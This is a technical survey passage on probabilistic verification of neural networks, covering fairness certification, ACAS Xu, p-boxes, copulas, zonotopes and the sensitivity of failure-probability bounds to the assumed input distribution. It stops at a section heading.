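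Even on the same population, the result can change with the fairness requirement. Bastani and colleagues checked DT44 and SVM6 for a causal form of fairness, which lets sex affect a decision through years of education but not directly. Both programs met this requirement under the second Bayesian network but failed demographic parity.

The size of the change also depends on how rare the event is. High salaries are common in these population models, and dependence lowered SVM4's ratio by only about a third. For a rare failure that requires several extreme inputs at once, dependence can change the probability by a factor of thousands.

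None of the safety experiments described so far compares independent and dependent inputs on the same network. The ACAS Xu results all use independent inputs. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda come closest with their small two-layer network, but they compare independent inputs with inputs whose dependence is unknown.

A comparison on ACAS Xu looks feasible because its networks have only five inputs. Someone could take the input boxes that the verifier has already decided and recompute their probabilities under a copula fitted to recorded aircraft encounters.

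Sampling would be harder if failures were rare. VeriFair's largest run on the FairSquare problems sampled about 2.5 million people. If the failure probability were one in a million, a run of that size would contain only two or three failures. Bastani and colleagues add that their method cannot verify adversarial robustness, because that requires searching for the worst input instead of averaging over inputs.

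### Who should choose the population model?

An employer who is allowed to choose the population model can choose one with independent inputs and get a valid proof that SVM4 is fair. That proof does not apply to a population in which women and men have different capital gains.

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Fairness as a Program Property* that a government agency could publish a population model, such as one based on census data. Organizations that use algorithms for important decisions would then have to measure fairness against it. This would stop employers from picking a convenient model and let outsiders compare programs using the same one.

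But an employer decides only about the people who apply, and they may differ from the population a census describes. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that a mortgage program may be fair for one set of applicants and unfair for another. A single official model would therefore be a sensible common standard but weak evidence about any particular employer.

Boetius and colleagues take a similar data-based approach in MiniACSIncome, a benchmark built from US census survey data, with versions that have one to eight inputs. They fit a Bayesian network to the data and use it as the population model for neural networks that predict income. The benchmark tests how well verifiers handle dependent inputs, but it has no version with independent inputs to show how much the dependence matters.

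VeriFair can run on real applicants as they arrive, so its users don't have to choose a population model. These applicants come from the right population by definition. But an unfair program may make many decisions before VeriFair has processed enough of them to detect the problem.

Boetius and colleagues also remark that an auditor could search for a distribution under which the program is unfair. This guards against a population model chosen to make the program look fair. But if the choice of distribution is unrestricted, the auditor can find any program unfair that accepts some people and refuses others, even if it ignores sex. If every woman in the model has features that the program refuses and every man has features that it accepts, the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's is 0.

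The auditor therefore has to limit the search to plausible populations, such as those that match published figures for each feature among women and among men. Even those figures don't determine the verdict in the two-feature example above, because the ratio can be above or below 0.85 depending on how the features vary together.

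## What can be certified when only part of the distribution is known?

When several distributions fit what an analyst knows, a certificate must give a range that contains the failure probability under every one of them. Extra knowledge rules out some of these distributions, so it can narrow the tightest possible range but cannot widen it.

The one-neuron network, which fails when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, shows how each piece of knowledge about the input distribution affects the limits on the failure probability. Every row of the table is true of two independent uniform inputs, but only the last row rules out all other distributions. The limits come from simple arithmetic and are the tightest possible without knowing more about the distribution.

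| What is known about the inputs | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Both lie between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Both also have mean 0.5 | 0 to 0.56 |
| Both also have variance 1/12 | 0 to 0.34 |
| They are also uncorrelated | 0 to 0.21 |
| Both are uniform, dependence unknown | 0 to 0.2 |
| Both are uniform and independent | 0.02 |

Knowing the exact marginals gives a barely tighter upper limit on the failure probability here than knowing the means, the variances and the correlation. The difference is larger for rarer failures. If the network fails only when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.98, the upper limit is about 0.15 given the means, variances and zero correlation, and 0.02 given the uniform marginals. If the inputs are also independent, the failure probability is 0.0002.

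### Only the input range

If an analyst knows only the range of the inputs, the distribution could put all its probability on a single point. The failure probability would then be 1 if the network fails at that point and 0 otherwise. So if the network fails on some inputs in the range but not all, the range alone doesn't rule out any failure probability between 0 and 1.

The exception is a property that worst-case verification can settle. Goubault and Putot checked whether two ACAS Xu networks give "clear of conflict" the lowest score throughout certain input regions. Both networks do, so the probability of that event is exactly 1 under every distribution on those regions. The method returned lower and upper bounds of 1 in about a quarter of a second.

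ProbStar's estimates for the same two cases were 0.977 and 0.989. About 0.013 of the probability of its Gaussian inputs lies outside the region. This does not account for both figures, so numerical error probably contributed too.

### Mean and covariance

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, need only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the inputs. Their method has two steps:

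1. Find an ellipsoid around the mean that contains the input with probability at least p.
2. Prove that the network is safe everywhere in the ellipsoid.

Every failure then lies outside the ellipsoid, so the failure probability is at most 1 − p. With n inputs, this ellipsoid works for every distribution with the given mean and covariance:

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n / (1 − p)

The left-hand side is a squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. Its average is n for all these distributions. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t, which gives the formula.

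If the inputs are Gaussian, a much smaller ellipsoid is enough. The table gives the radius in standard deviations for two inputs.

| Probability inside | Any distribution | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 3.7 |
| 0.999999 | 1,414 | 5.3 |

To certify a failure probability of one in a million without assuming a Gaussian, the analyst would have to prove the network safe up to 1,414 standard deviations from the mean. Real inputs rarely have such a range. For two uncorrelated uniform inputs, even the corners of the square are only 2.4 standard deviations from its centre, so the ellipse covers the whole square once p reaches 2/3. The method then cannot prove that the failure probability is below 1/3 unless the network never fails.

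### The price of generality

Part of this looseness comes from the ellipsoid, which has to allow for inputs that are extreme in any direction. Many failures lie in only one direction, such as a high score. For a single variable, the one-sided Chebyshev bound, also called Cantelli's inequality, limits the probability of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean to

1 / (1 + k²).

At four standard deviations, this bound is 1/17, or about 0.059. The ellipsoid gives a bound of 5/16, or about 0.31, for a network with five inputs whose nearest failure is at the same distance.

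A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than four standard deviations with probability 0.000032, so Cantelli's limit of 1/17 is about 1,900 times higher. No lower limit is possible from the mean and covariance alone, because a variable that is 4 with probability 1/17 and −0.25 otherwise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it reaches the limit exactly. An analyst needs more than this information to rule out such a distribution.

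Cantelli's inequality also suits verifiers that replace the network with a linear function of its inputs. They could use the bound 1/(1 + k²) in place of the Gaussian probability they use now.

### How the semidefinite program works

Fazlyab and colleagues carry out step 2 by describing each ReLU with algebra. The equation y = max(0, x) is equivalent to three conditions:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy

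The last condition forces y to be either 0 or x, and the other two ensure that it is the larger. Another inequality requires the outputs of two neurons to differ in the same direction as their inputs, and by no more than the inputs do.

The method then looks for a weighted combination of these conditions that proves the desired limit. Suppose one ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so that 1 − x² ≥ 0, and the goal is to show that y² ≤ 1. The following identity does it:

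(y² − 1) + (1 − x²) − 2(y² − xy) = −(x − y)²

The right-hand side is never positive. On the left, 1 − x² is never negative and y² − xy is zero, so y² − 1 cannot be positive.

For a whole network, the weights on the conditions (1 and −2 in the example) become unknowns. A semidefinite program, a type of optimization over matrices that computers can solve efficiently, finds weights that prove that all outputs lie within as small an ellipsoid as possible. If the ellipsoid lies inside the safe region, the network is safe with probability at least p. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the true set of outputs may be smaller than the ellipsoid.

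The only experiment uses random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 10, 30 or 50 neurons, and two outputs. Fazlyab and colleagues plot the 95% output ellipsoid against 10,000 sampled outputs. The inputs are Gaussian, so the experiment does not show how loose the result becomes when only the mean and covariance are known.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) improves on earlier descriptions of ReLU by adding tighter conditions, and uses them to verify three ACAS Xu properties on all the networks to which those properties apply. These are worst-case results, but the same kind of proof can serve as step 2 for any region whose probability is known to be at least p. However, a better description of ReLU cannot reduce the size of the input ellipsoid.

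### Marginals without dependence

Suppose a network gives a wrong command only when two sensors are faulty at once, and each is faulty with probability 0.001. If the faults are independent, both occur with probability 0.000001. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability lies between 0 and 0.001. It is 0 if one fault rules out the other, and 0.001 if a shared power supply causes both.

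These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds applied to two events with probabilities a and b:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(a, b)

Partial knowledge of the dependence may not reduce the upper limit, which is the one that matters. For example, if an engineer is sure that one fault never makes the other less likely, the lower limit rises to 0.000001 but the upper limit stays at 0.001.

A verifier that covers the failure set with boxes could apply the bounds to each box and add up the results, but that wastes information. In the one-neuron example, dividing each input's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells, only three of which can contain failures. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper one, except the last, which also includes 1. Each of the three cells could have a probability of up to 0.1, so the limits add up to 0.3. The cells' total probability cannot be that high, because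 they all require x₁ ≥ 0.8.

A linear program avoids the waste by treating the probability of each cell as an unknown, requiring the probabilities in each row and column to add up to the known marginals, and maximizing the total probability of the three cells. The maximum is 0.2, which is also the exact limit.

The drawback is the number of unknowns. Five inputs with 20 intervals each give 3.2 million cells, and ten inputs give about 10¹³.

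### Marginals that are only partly known

A p-box describes an uncertain marginal by a lower and an upper cumulative distribution function. If the two curves coincide, the distribution is fully known. If only the range is known, the curves are as far apart as that range allows.

Some cases fall in between, such as a Gaussian input with standard deviation 1 and a mean somewhere between 0 and 1. The probability that this input is at least 2 is between 0.023 and 0.159, and the p-box gives the same limits. The p-box is much less precise about values in the middle. Under any of these Gaussians, the probability of an input between 0.4 and 0.6 is at most 0.08, but the p-box allows up to 0.45 because it also contains distributions of other shapes that fit between the curves.

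Goubault and colleagues ask a question of this kind about the two-layer network, which fails when x₂ = 1 and x₁ ≥ 1. They assume that x₁ is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66, and that x₂ has a mean between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.33.

If the inputs are independent and values outside the allowed range are moved to its edge, simple arithmetic gives a failure probability between about 0.00003 and 0.03. This thousandfold range comes mostly from uncertainty about the mean of x₂. The calculation is exact, so only better information about the inputs can narrow the range.

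### Focal elements

Computers cannot store arbitrary curves, so Goubault and Putot turn each p-box into a Dempster-Shafer structure, a finite list of intervals with a probability attached to each. The intervals are called focal elements. For x₁ uniform between −2 and 2, two focal elements are enough for a rough description:

- between −2 and 0, with probability 0.5
- between 0 and 2, with probability 0.5

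How the probability is distributed within each interval is unknown. The lower limit for an event therefore includes only the probability of focal elements entirely inside the event, while the upper limit includes the probability of every element that overlaps it. For the event x₁ ≥ 0.5, the limits are 0 and 0.5. They become 0.25 and 0.5 with four focal elements of length 1. The true probability is 0.375.

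Two operations carry these structures through a ReLU network.

**Addition.** If the variables are independent, the method combines every focal element of one with every focal element of the other, adds the intervals and multiplies the probabilities. Describe x₂, which is uniform between −1 and 1, by the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ then has four focal elements, each with probability 0.25:

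[−2, 1], [−3, 0], [0, 3] and [−1, 2]

The list grows with every addition, so the software merges elements to keep its length constant. Merging these four in pairs gives [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], each with probability 0.5. The merged list is less precise but still valid.

If the dependence between the inputs is unknown, the four probabilities are also unknown, and only their totals for each input are fixed. A value of −2.5 or less is possible only in the interval [−3, 0], so the upper bound on its probability is 0.25 if the inputs are independent and 0.5 if their dependence is unknown.

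ReLU changes each negative endpoint of an interval to zero and leaves the probabilities the same. The intervals [−3, 1] and [−1, 3] become [0, 1] and [0, 3].

Neurons that share inputs depend on one another, even if the original inputs are independent. Goubault and Putot therefore use addition with unknown dependence from the next layer on, which makes the bounds wider but keeps them correct.

### Wide bounds on a probability that never changes

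With 100 focal elements per input and uniform marginals, the method gives these limits for the two-layer network.

| Event | Independent inputs | Unknown dependence | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₂ ≥ 2 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| y₁ ≤ −2 | 0 to 0.07 | 0 to 0.26 | 0 |

Each of these two probabilities depends on only one marginal, so the whole increase in the width of their intervals comes from the analysis. Goubault and Putot cite the intervals as an example of how strongly the assumptions about the inputs affect the results, but here the assumptions affect only the computed bounds.

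More focal elements do not solve the problem. With 1,000, the limits on the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 for independent inputs are 0.062 and 0.502. The output y₂ is the sum of two neurons, h₁ and h₂. Each neuron reaches 2 with probability 0.0625, and the sum is then at least 2 whatever the other neuron's value, so the probability is at least 0.0625. A sum of 2 requires at least one neuron to reach 1, and each does so with probability 0.25, so the probability is at most 0.5. Improving on 0.0625 and 0.5 requires using the dependence between the neurons, which the method has discarded.

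When the dependence between x₁ and x₂ is unknown, the method assumes the worst case for each neuron separately. The preactivation x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 with probability 1/2 if x₂ = 1 − x₁ whenever x₁ is positive. The preactivation x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 with probability 1/2 if x₂ = x₁ − 1 whenever x₁ is positive. No joint distribution can achieve both, but the method still adds the two probabilities to get an upper bound of 1.

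### Zonotopes keep track of shared inputs

Intervals lose information because the pair (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) fills a slanted rectangle, and an interval for each coordinate replaces it with a larger upright box. A zonotope can represent the slanted shape exactly. It is a simple kind of star, the shape that ProbStar uses, and consists of the points

c + g₁ε₁ + … + gₚεₚ

where each ε can take any value between −1 and 1. Variables that use the same ε stay linked through a linear layer. At a ReLU whose input can take either sign, the method replaces the ReLU with a sloping band that contains it and adds a new ε for the position inside the band.

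Goubault and Putot try this in two ways. The simpler version passes one zonotope for the entire input range through the network and attaches the focal elements to the symbols ε. It gives the second output of the two-layer network as

y₂ = 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.75ε₃ + 0.75ε₄.

Here ε₁ represents x₁, while ε₃ and ε₄ come from the two ReLUs. The symbol for x₂ has cancelled, so dependence between the inputs cannot affect the bound on y₂. With 100 focal elements, the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 is bounded between 0 and 0.76, whether the inputs are independent or their dependence is unknown. This range is still wide because nothing is known about the distributions of ε₃ and ε₄.

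The more precise version first splits the inputs so that each combination of focal elements becomes its own zonotope. Most of these are small enough that the input to each ReLU has a fixed sign, so passing them through the network adds no error. The bounds on the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 become 0.25 and 0.26. This version assumes that the inputs are independent, because it multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of each combination.

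The number of zonotopes is the product of the numbers of focal elements for each input. For the ACAS Xu property discussed earlier, Goubault and Putot used 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 focal elements for the five inputs, which makes 600,000 zonotopes. They also tested a loop that chooses these numbers automatically by checking which input matters most. For network 1-6, the loop took 112 seconds and gave lower and upper probability limits of 0 and 0.028.

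These benchmark runs use independent Gaussian inputs with known means and standard deviations. The method accepts imprecise marginals, but the runs do not show how wide its bounds become for a realistic network with uncertain input marginals.

### A known copula

Goubault and colleagues extend the interval method to dependent inputs whose copula is known, even if the marginals are imprecise. Each focal element corresponds to a range of quantiles, such as the lowest tenth of an input's values. A combination of focal elements therefore corresponds to a rectangle of quantiles, and the copula gives its probability, just as it does for a box of inputs.

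The method also records which combinations of inputs lead to each interval of each neuron. It can then compute how likely the neurons are to fall in particular intervals together, so it no longer has to treat their dependence as unknown. The table gives the limits on the probability that y₂ ≥ 2 for the two-layer network.

| Inputs | Focal elements | Intervals alone | Intervals with copula | Small zonotopes |
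|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Uniform | 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0.248 to 0.252 | 0.25 to 0.251 |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0 to 0.27 | 0 to 0.98 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Gaussian | 100 | 0 to 0.186 | 0.05 to 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Gaussian | 1,000 | 0.003 to 0.182 | 0.064 to 0.093 | 0.066 to 0.067 |

With uniform inputs, tracking the dependence removes nearly all the excess width. With Gaussian inputs and only ten focal elements, the upper limit rises from 0.27 to 0.98.

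The treatment of ReLU is a likely cause. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the output has a positive probability of being exactly zero, and the copula is not unique there. To avoid this, the method merges all focal elements that contain zero or negative values, which loses a lot of precision when there are few elements.

Goubault and colleagues also note that the interval method gets less precise as networks get deeper and takes more computation than zonotopes.

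### Braking trains

Activation functions that always increase, such as the sigmoid, don't have this problem, because they leave the copula unchanged. Goubault and colleagues use sigmoid networks for their realistic example. The networks have between one and eight layers and imitate the braking rules of the European Train Control System. Their inputs are the positions of two trains, one of which is assumed to have stopped, and the speed of the other. Each network has one output for braking and one for not braking, and the decision is to brake if the first is at least as large as the second.

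The scenarios differ in how much they say about the trains:

- **Unrestricted:** both positions lie between 0 and 50,000, and the speed between 0 and 150.
- **Ordered:** the ranges are the same, but the first train's position must be greater than the second's.
- **Far apart:** the positions are fixed at 15,000 and 35,000, the speed is between 25 and 150, and the rules give no reason to brake.
- **Too close:** both positions are between 0 and 800, the speed is between 25 and 150, and the network should always brake.

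Goubault and colleagues bound the probability of braking in every scenario, once with precise uniform inputs and once with imprecise Gaussian ones.

In the last two scenarios, the correct answer is known to be 0 for trains that are far apart and 1 for trains that are too close. If the certified range excludes the correct value, the network breaks the rule on some inputs. If the range includes the correct value but is wide, the network may break the rule or the analysis may be loose.

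The ordering condition x₁ > x₂ changes the distribution of each position as well as the dependence between them. If the positions are initially independent and uniform, the condition gives them a correlation of 0.5 and makes high values of x₁ and low values of x₂ more common. Since the condition holds half the time, imposing it can at most double the probability of braking.

### Checking for loose bounds by sampling

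A certified range may be wide because little is known about the inputs or because the analysis is crude, and the range alone does not show which. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) address this by sampling from the input p-boxes and running the samples through the network. They prove that the samples represent the output uncertainty accurately if they cover the p-boxes densely enough, and they bound the error. On ACAS Xu, they use the method both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how loose the set-based bounds are.

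If some distribution that fits the available knowledge gives a failure probability of 0.05, no valid upper limit on that probability can be lower than 0.05. A certified limit of 0.06 would then be close to the lowest possible, while a limit of 0.5 might be loose.

A limit that seems too high might still be necessary, because the sampled distributions may miss the worst one. For example, an analyst who tried only independent, equal and opposed inputs on the one-neuron network would wrongly conclude that the limit of 0.2 is twice as high as necessary.

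### When the copula is uncertain too

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues cover the most general case, in which neither the marginals nor the dependence is fully known. They replace the copula with an imprecise copula, a pair of lower and upper functions that bound every copula considered possible. The probability of each combination of focal elements then also becomes an interval.

These intervals can be wide even when the copula is known quite well. Suppose the copula differs from independence by at most 0.01 everywhere. Under independence, the probability that both inputs are between their 40th and 60th percentiles is 0.04. Computing this probability means adding and subtracting four copula values, each uncertain by 0.01, so the limits are 0 and 0.08.

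The limits are less informative for rare events. The probability that two inputs both exceed their 99.9th percentile can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001, the same range as for the two faulty sensors with unknown dependence. To certify rare joint failures, the analyst needs information about the extreme corner of the copula, because a small average error is not enough.

The method adds up these intervals using the fact that the probabilities total 1. For example, suppose a failing region has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and two safe regions have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.3 and 0.4. The safe regions can account for at most 0.8, so the failing region must have a probability of at least 0.2.

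ReLU again requires merging focal elements, because imprecise marginals don't determine exactly how much probability ends up at zero. ReLU maps a focal element from −3 to −1 to 0, and one from −0.5 to 2 to the interval from 0 to 2. The method merges the results into a single element from 0 to 2, which loses the information that some of the probability was definitely at zero.

Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues prove that the final bounds hold for every joint distribution compatible with the stated marginals and dependence. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and the number of focal elements grows exponentially with each linear step. A hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has 50 neurons, so even two focal elements per neuron would make 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations.

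The paper leaves implementation and benchmarks to future work, and predicts that this work will need better ways of merging focal elements to keep the computation manageable. It shows that certification under this kind of uncertainty is possible in principle, but how tight the limits would be on a useful network is unknown.

### Keeping the uncertainty at the inputs

For networks with few inputs, reusing sets that have already been computed may take less computation. The 600,000 zonotopes that Goubault and Putot computed for ACAS Xu remain valid if the inputs are dependent, as do the boxes from branch and bound. Only their probabilities need to change.

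A linear program could find the worst case directly, as in the ten-by-ten example. It would have 600,000 unknown probabilities and 146 constraints from the marginals, one for each focal element of each input. Ordinary solvers should be able to handle that size. Limits on the copula at particular quantiles are also linear constraints, so an analyst could add whatever is known about the dependence and see how far the upper limit falls.

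This approach would avoid the repeated worst-case assumptions that ruin the interval method on the two-layer network. The number of zonotopes would still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so it would not work for images.

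## How far can a certified probability move if the assumed distribution is wrong?

If an analyst can name an alternative distribution, a verifier that works with boxes can recompute its limits without examining the network again. If the analyst knows only that the true distribution is close to the assumed one, formulas give the highest possible failure probability. For rare failures, this limit can be many times the probability under the assumed distribution. A failure probability of 0.0001 under independent Gaussian inputs can rise to about 0.023 under a distribution no further away than a pair of inputs with a correlation of 0.43. The correlated pair itself gives a failure probability far below 0.023.

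### Recomputing the limits from the same boxes

The one-neuron network fails when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8. Earlier, a few boxes gave valid limits on its failure probability under four input distributions. For the same distributions, the table gives the limits computed with the ten-by-ten grid from the previous section and the probability left undecided. The cell where both inputs are at least 0.9 always fails, the cells directly to its left and below it are undecided, and the other 97 cells are safe. The lower limit is the probability of the unsafe cell, and the upper limit adds the probabilities of the two undecided cells.

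| Inputs | Unsafe cell | Undecided cells | Limits | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, independent | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Uniform, equal | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Uniform, worst dependence | 0 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Triangular, independent | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 to 0.0028 | 0.00107 |

### Searching over every dependence

For uniform marginals, the linear programme from the previous section shows that the failure probability is at most 0.2 under any dependence between the inputs. The solver also returns a weight (a dual variable) for each row and column of the grid, and these weights prove the limit. The row and column weights must add up to at least 1 on every cell that might fail and at least 0 on every other cell. The limit is the sum of each weight times its marginal probability. Here, a weight of 1 on the two columns with x₁ ≥ 0.8 and 0 everywhere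 else gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Anyone can check this by addition, so a rounding error in the solver cannot produce a false certificate unnoticed.

The boxes from branch and bound differ in size and do not form a grid, but the programme can still use them with weaker constraints. For any value c of input x₁, the boxes entirely below c can have a total probability of at most F₁(c), and those entirely above it at most 1 − F₁(c). Every joint distribution with the right marginals satisfies these constraints, so the limit is valid, though it may be higher than necessary.

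Knowing more about the dependence can lower the limit a lot. Suppose the analyst is confident that no cell is more than twice as probable as under independence. Each of the three cells then has a probability of at most 0.02, and the limit falls from 0.2 to 0.06. Smaller cells would lower the limit further, toward 0.04, which is twice the exact failure probability for independent inputs.

### Leftover boxes can become important

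Boetius et al. and Li et al. split the most probable boxes first, so the undecided boxes may be large in volume. Li et al. stop once the total probability of those boxes is below a chosen threshold, but another distribution may assign them more probability and widen the gap between the limits.

For example, if the starting region holds 99.999% of the probability of a single Gaussian input, it extends about 4.4 standard deviations to either side of the mean and leaves 0.00001 in the tails. If the real standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed one, the tails outside that region hold 0.0032, about 320 times as much. The recomputed upper limit on the failure probability then cannot fall below 0.0032, however well the network performs.

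Further splitting under the new distribution would narrow the gap again. An analyst who plans to use several distributions could rank each box by its highest probability under any of them.

When inputs are correlated, the probability of a box may have no closed formula, and a sampling estimate of it is not a certified bound. Luo, Filieri and Zhou (2020) point out in *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* that each box would then need its own sampling estimate, with an error that the analyst has to carry through to the final result.

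### Reweighting samples

Samples can serve a second distribution too. Luo and colleagues describe the standard technique, importance sampling, which draws inputs from one distribution and corrects for the difference by weighting each draw:

weight = density under the new distribution / density under the old one

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failing draws' weights divided by the total number of draws. Suppose 1,000 independent uniform draws for the one-neuron network contain 20 failures. Under the triangular distribution, the weight of a failing draw is 16(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), which averages about 0.053 over the failure set. The estimate is then 20 × 0.053 / 1,000, or about 0.0011, which agrees with the exact value.

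Reweighting works poorly when many inputs change at once. If a few draws have huge weights and the rest have weights near zero, the estimate depends mostly on those few. The effective sample size, which is the number of draws divided by the average squared weight, is roughly the number of direct draws from the new distribution that would be as informative.

For two independent standard Gaussian inputs reweighted to have correlation ρ, the average squared weight is

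1 / (1 − ρ²)

For ρ = 0.5, the factor is 4/3, so 1,000 draws count as 750. The factors for separate pairs multiply. With 100 inputs in 50 such pairs, the factor is (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million, so a million draws would count as less than one.

A failure set that restricts only a few inputs is easier to handle, because the analyst can base the weights on those inputs alone. But the analyst has to know which inputs the set restricts, and a sample does not prove this.

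Even with a single input, the average squared weight is infinite if the new distribution is a Gaussian with a standard deviation more than √2 times the old one. A distribution such as x₂ = x₁, which puts all its probability on a line, has no density from which to calculate weights, although the boxes handled that case easily.

Reusing a sample can also invalidate its confidence level. *ProCerDCL* (2026), a sampling verifier for the compilers that optimize deep-learning models, issues each verdict for one specified distribution. If the user picks a distribution after seeing earlier results, the guarantee holds only if a new sample is drawn. The same problem arises when an analyst reweights one sample fifty times and reports the most interesting result.

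### Sensitivity indices from reliability engineering

Engineers who study failures of physical systems use reweighting to measure how sensitive a failure probability is to the assumed input distribution. In *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis*, Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues (2012) change the density of one input and measure how much the failure probability changes. They reuse the simulations from the original estimate, so computing their sensitivity index requires no further runs of the model.

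*Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (2013), which applies the idea to carbon dioxide storage, uses the relative change:

index = (new failure probability − old failure probability) / old failure probability

The index is 0 if the failure probability stays the same, −1 if failures disappear, and has no upper limit. For the one-neuron network, suppose the density of x₁ rises linearly from 0.7 to 1.3 instead of staying at 1. The mean of x₁ then rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the failure probability rises from 0.02 to 0.0252, so the index is 0.26.

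*Sensitivity analysis using perturbed-law based indices for quantiles* (2017) describes a version that multiplies the joint density by the ratio of one input's new marginal density to its old one. Independent inputs stay independent under this change. The index therefore measures sensitivity to one marginal at a time, and a small index for every input is not evidence that dependence can be ignored.

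The same definition would work for dependence between inputs. Suppose a network fails when two independent Gaussian inputs both exceed their 99th percentiles, which has probability 0.0001. A correlation of 0.1 raises this probability to 0.00019, which gives an index of 0.93.

The network verifiers described so far do not report such indices. The method would work on neural networks, since it needs only random inputs and a record of which ones failed. An analyst could also use saved boxes to put certified limits on the index.

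### Limits for every nearby distribution

An index describes one change at a time. To cover every distribution near the assumed one, the analyst must choose a measure of distance and a maximum distance, or radius. Let P be the assumed distribution, with failure probability p, and let Q be any other distribution, with failure probability q.

**Total variation.** This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. Failure is an event, so if the total variation is at most t,

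q ≤ p + t.

Moving probability t from safe inputs to failing ones gives a distribution that reaches this limit. With p = 0.0001 and t = 0.01, the limit is 0.0101, about a hundred times p.

**Density ratio.** If the density of Q is nowhere more than R times that of P, then

q ≤ Rp.

Under this limit, failures that are rare under the assumed distribution remain rare under the true one, but the limit rests on a strong assumption. The factor of 80 given earlier between Gaussian and uniform inputs for ACAS Xu was a limit of this type. For two Gaussian inputs with a correlation of 0.5, the ratio of their joint density to the independent density is at most about 23 when both inputs are within three standard deviations of their means. The ratio is unbounded further out, so no finite R works for the full distribution.

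The **Kullback–Leibler divergence** of Q from P is the average, over inputs drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of Q's density divided by P's. It is measured in nats, is zero if the distributions are the same, and has no maximum. Lemaître and colleagues base several of their input changes on it.

If one only records whether an input fails, the divergence between the two records cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions. A divergence of at most D therefore implies

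q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D,

and the largest q that satisfies this is the limit. For p = 0.0001 and D = 0.1, it is about 0.0226.

The table gives the highest possible failure probability under each assumption.

| Assumed failure probability | Total variation 0.01 | Density ratio 2 | Divergence 0.01 | Divergence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 0.0038 | 0.023 |
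| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | 0.000002 | 0.0016 | 0.012 |

In the last column, the assumed probability falls by a factor of 20,000 from top to bottom, but the limit falls by a factor of only nine, so improving the network hardly helps. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.0001 for every distribution within 0.1 nats, we would need the failure set to have a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁹ under the assumed distribution.

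### What a divergence of 0.1 nats can really do

A Gaussian pair with correlation ρ has a divergence from independence of

−½ ln(1 − ρ²),

which equals 0.1 for ρ = 0.43. An analyst who cannot rule out a correlation of that size might conclude that a certified 0.0001 could really be 0.023. That would be too pessimistic.

The distribution that reaches 0.023 has about 226 times the assumed density everywhere in the failure set and 0.98 times the assumed density everywhere else. It is unusual because the whole divergence goes toward raising the probability of the inputs that this particular network gets wrong. A correlation changes the density all over the plane, mostly at inputs unrelated to the failure.

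The next table shows ordinary changes to standard Gaussian inputs. Each change has a divergence of 0.1 nats, and each failure set has probability 0.0001 before the change.

| Change | Network fails when | New failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of one input rises by 0.45 | that input is very high | 0.0005 |
| Correlation of 0.43 | the sum of two inputs is very high | 0.0009 |
| Correlation of 0.43 | both inputs exceed their 99th percentiles | 0.001 |
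| Correlation of 0.43 | the inputs are where the density ratio is highest | 0.0012 |
| Standard deviation of one input rises by 33% | that input is very high | 0.0026 |
| Worst change within 0.1 nats | any failure set | 0.023 |

The fourth row shows the worst case for any network under this correlation. Among all failure sets with the same probability under independence, the set of inputs with the highest density ratios becomes the most probable when the inputs are correlated. Even then, the correlation would multiply the failure probability by about 12, not 226.

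The general limit is still correct, and nobody can lower it without more information about Q. But an analyst who can describe the likely errors, such as a correlation between 0 and 0.43, should compute the failure probability over that range instead of converting the range to a divergence.

Divergence can also greatly overstate the effect of a wrong distribution. If two uniform inputs are always equal, they lie on the diagonal of the square, which has no area. Their joint distribution therefore has an infinite divergence from that of two independent inputs, and a total variation of 1. Both limits then allow any failure probability up to 1. In the one-neuron network, the actual failure probability is 0.1, which is lower than the 0.109 that the table allows for a divergence of only 0.1.

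### Moving inputs a short distance

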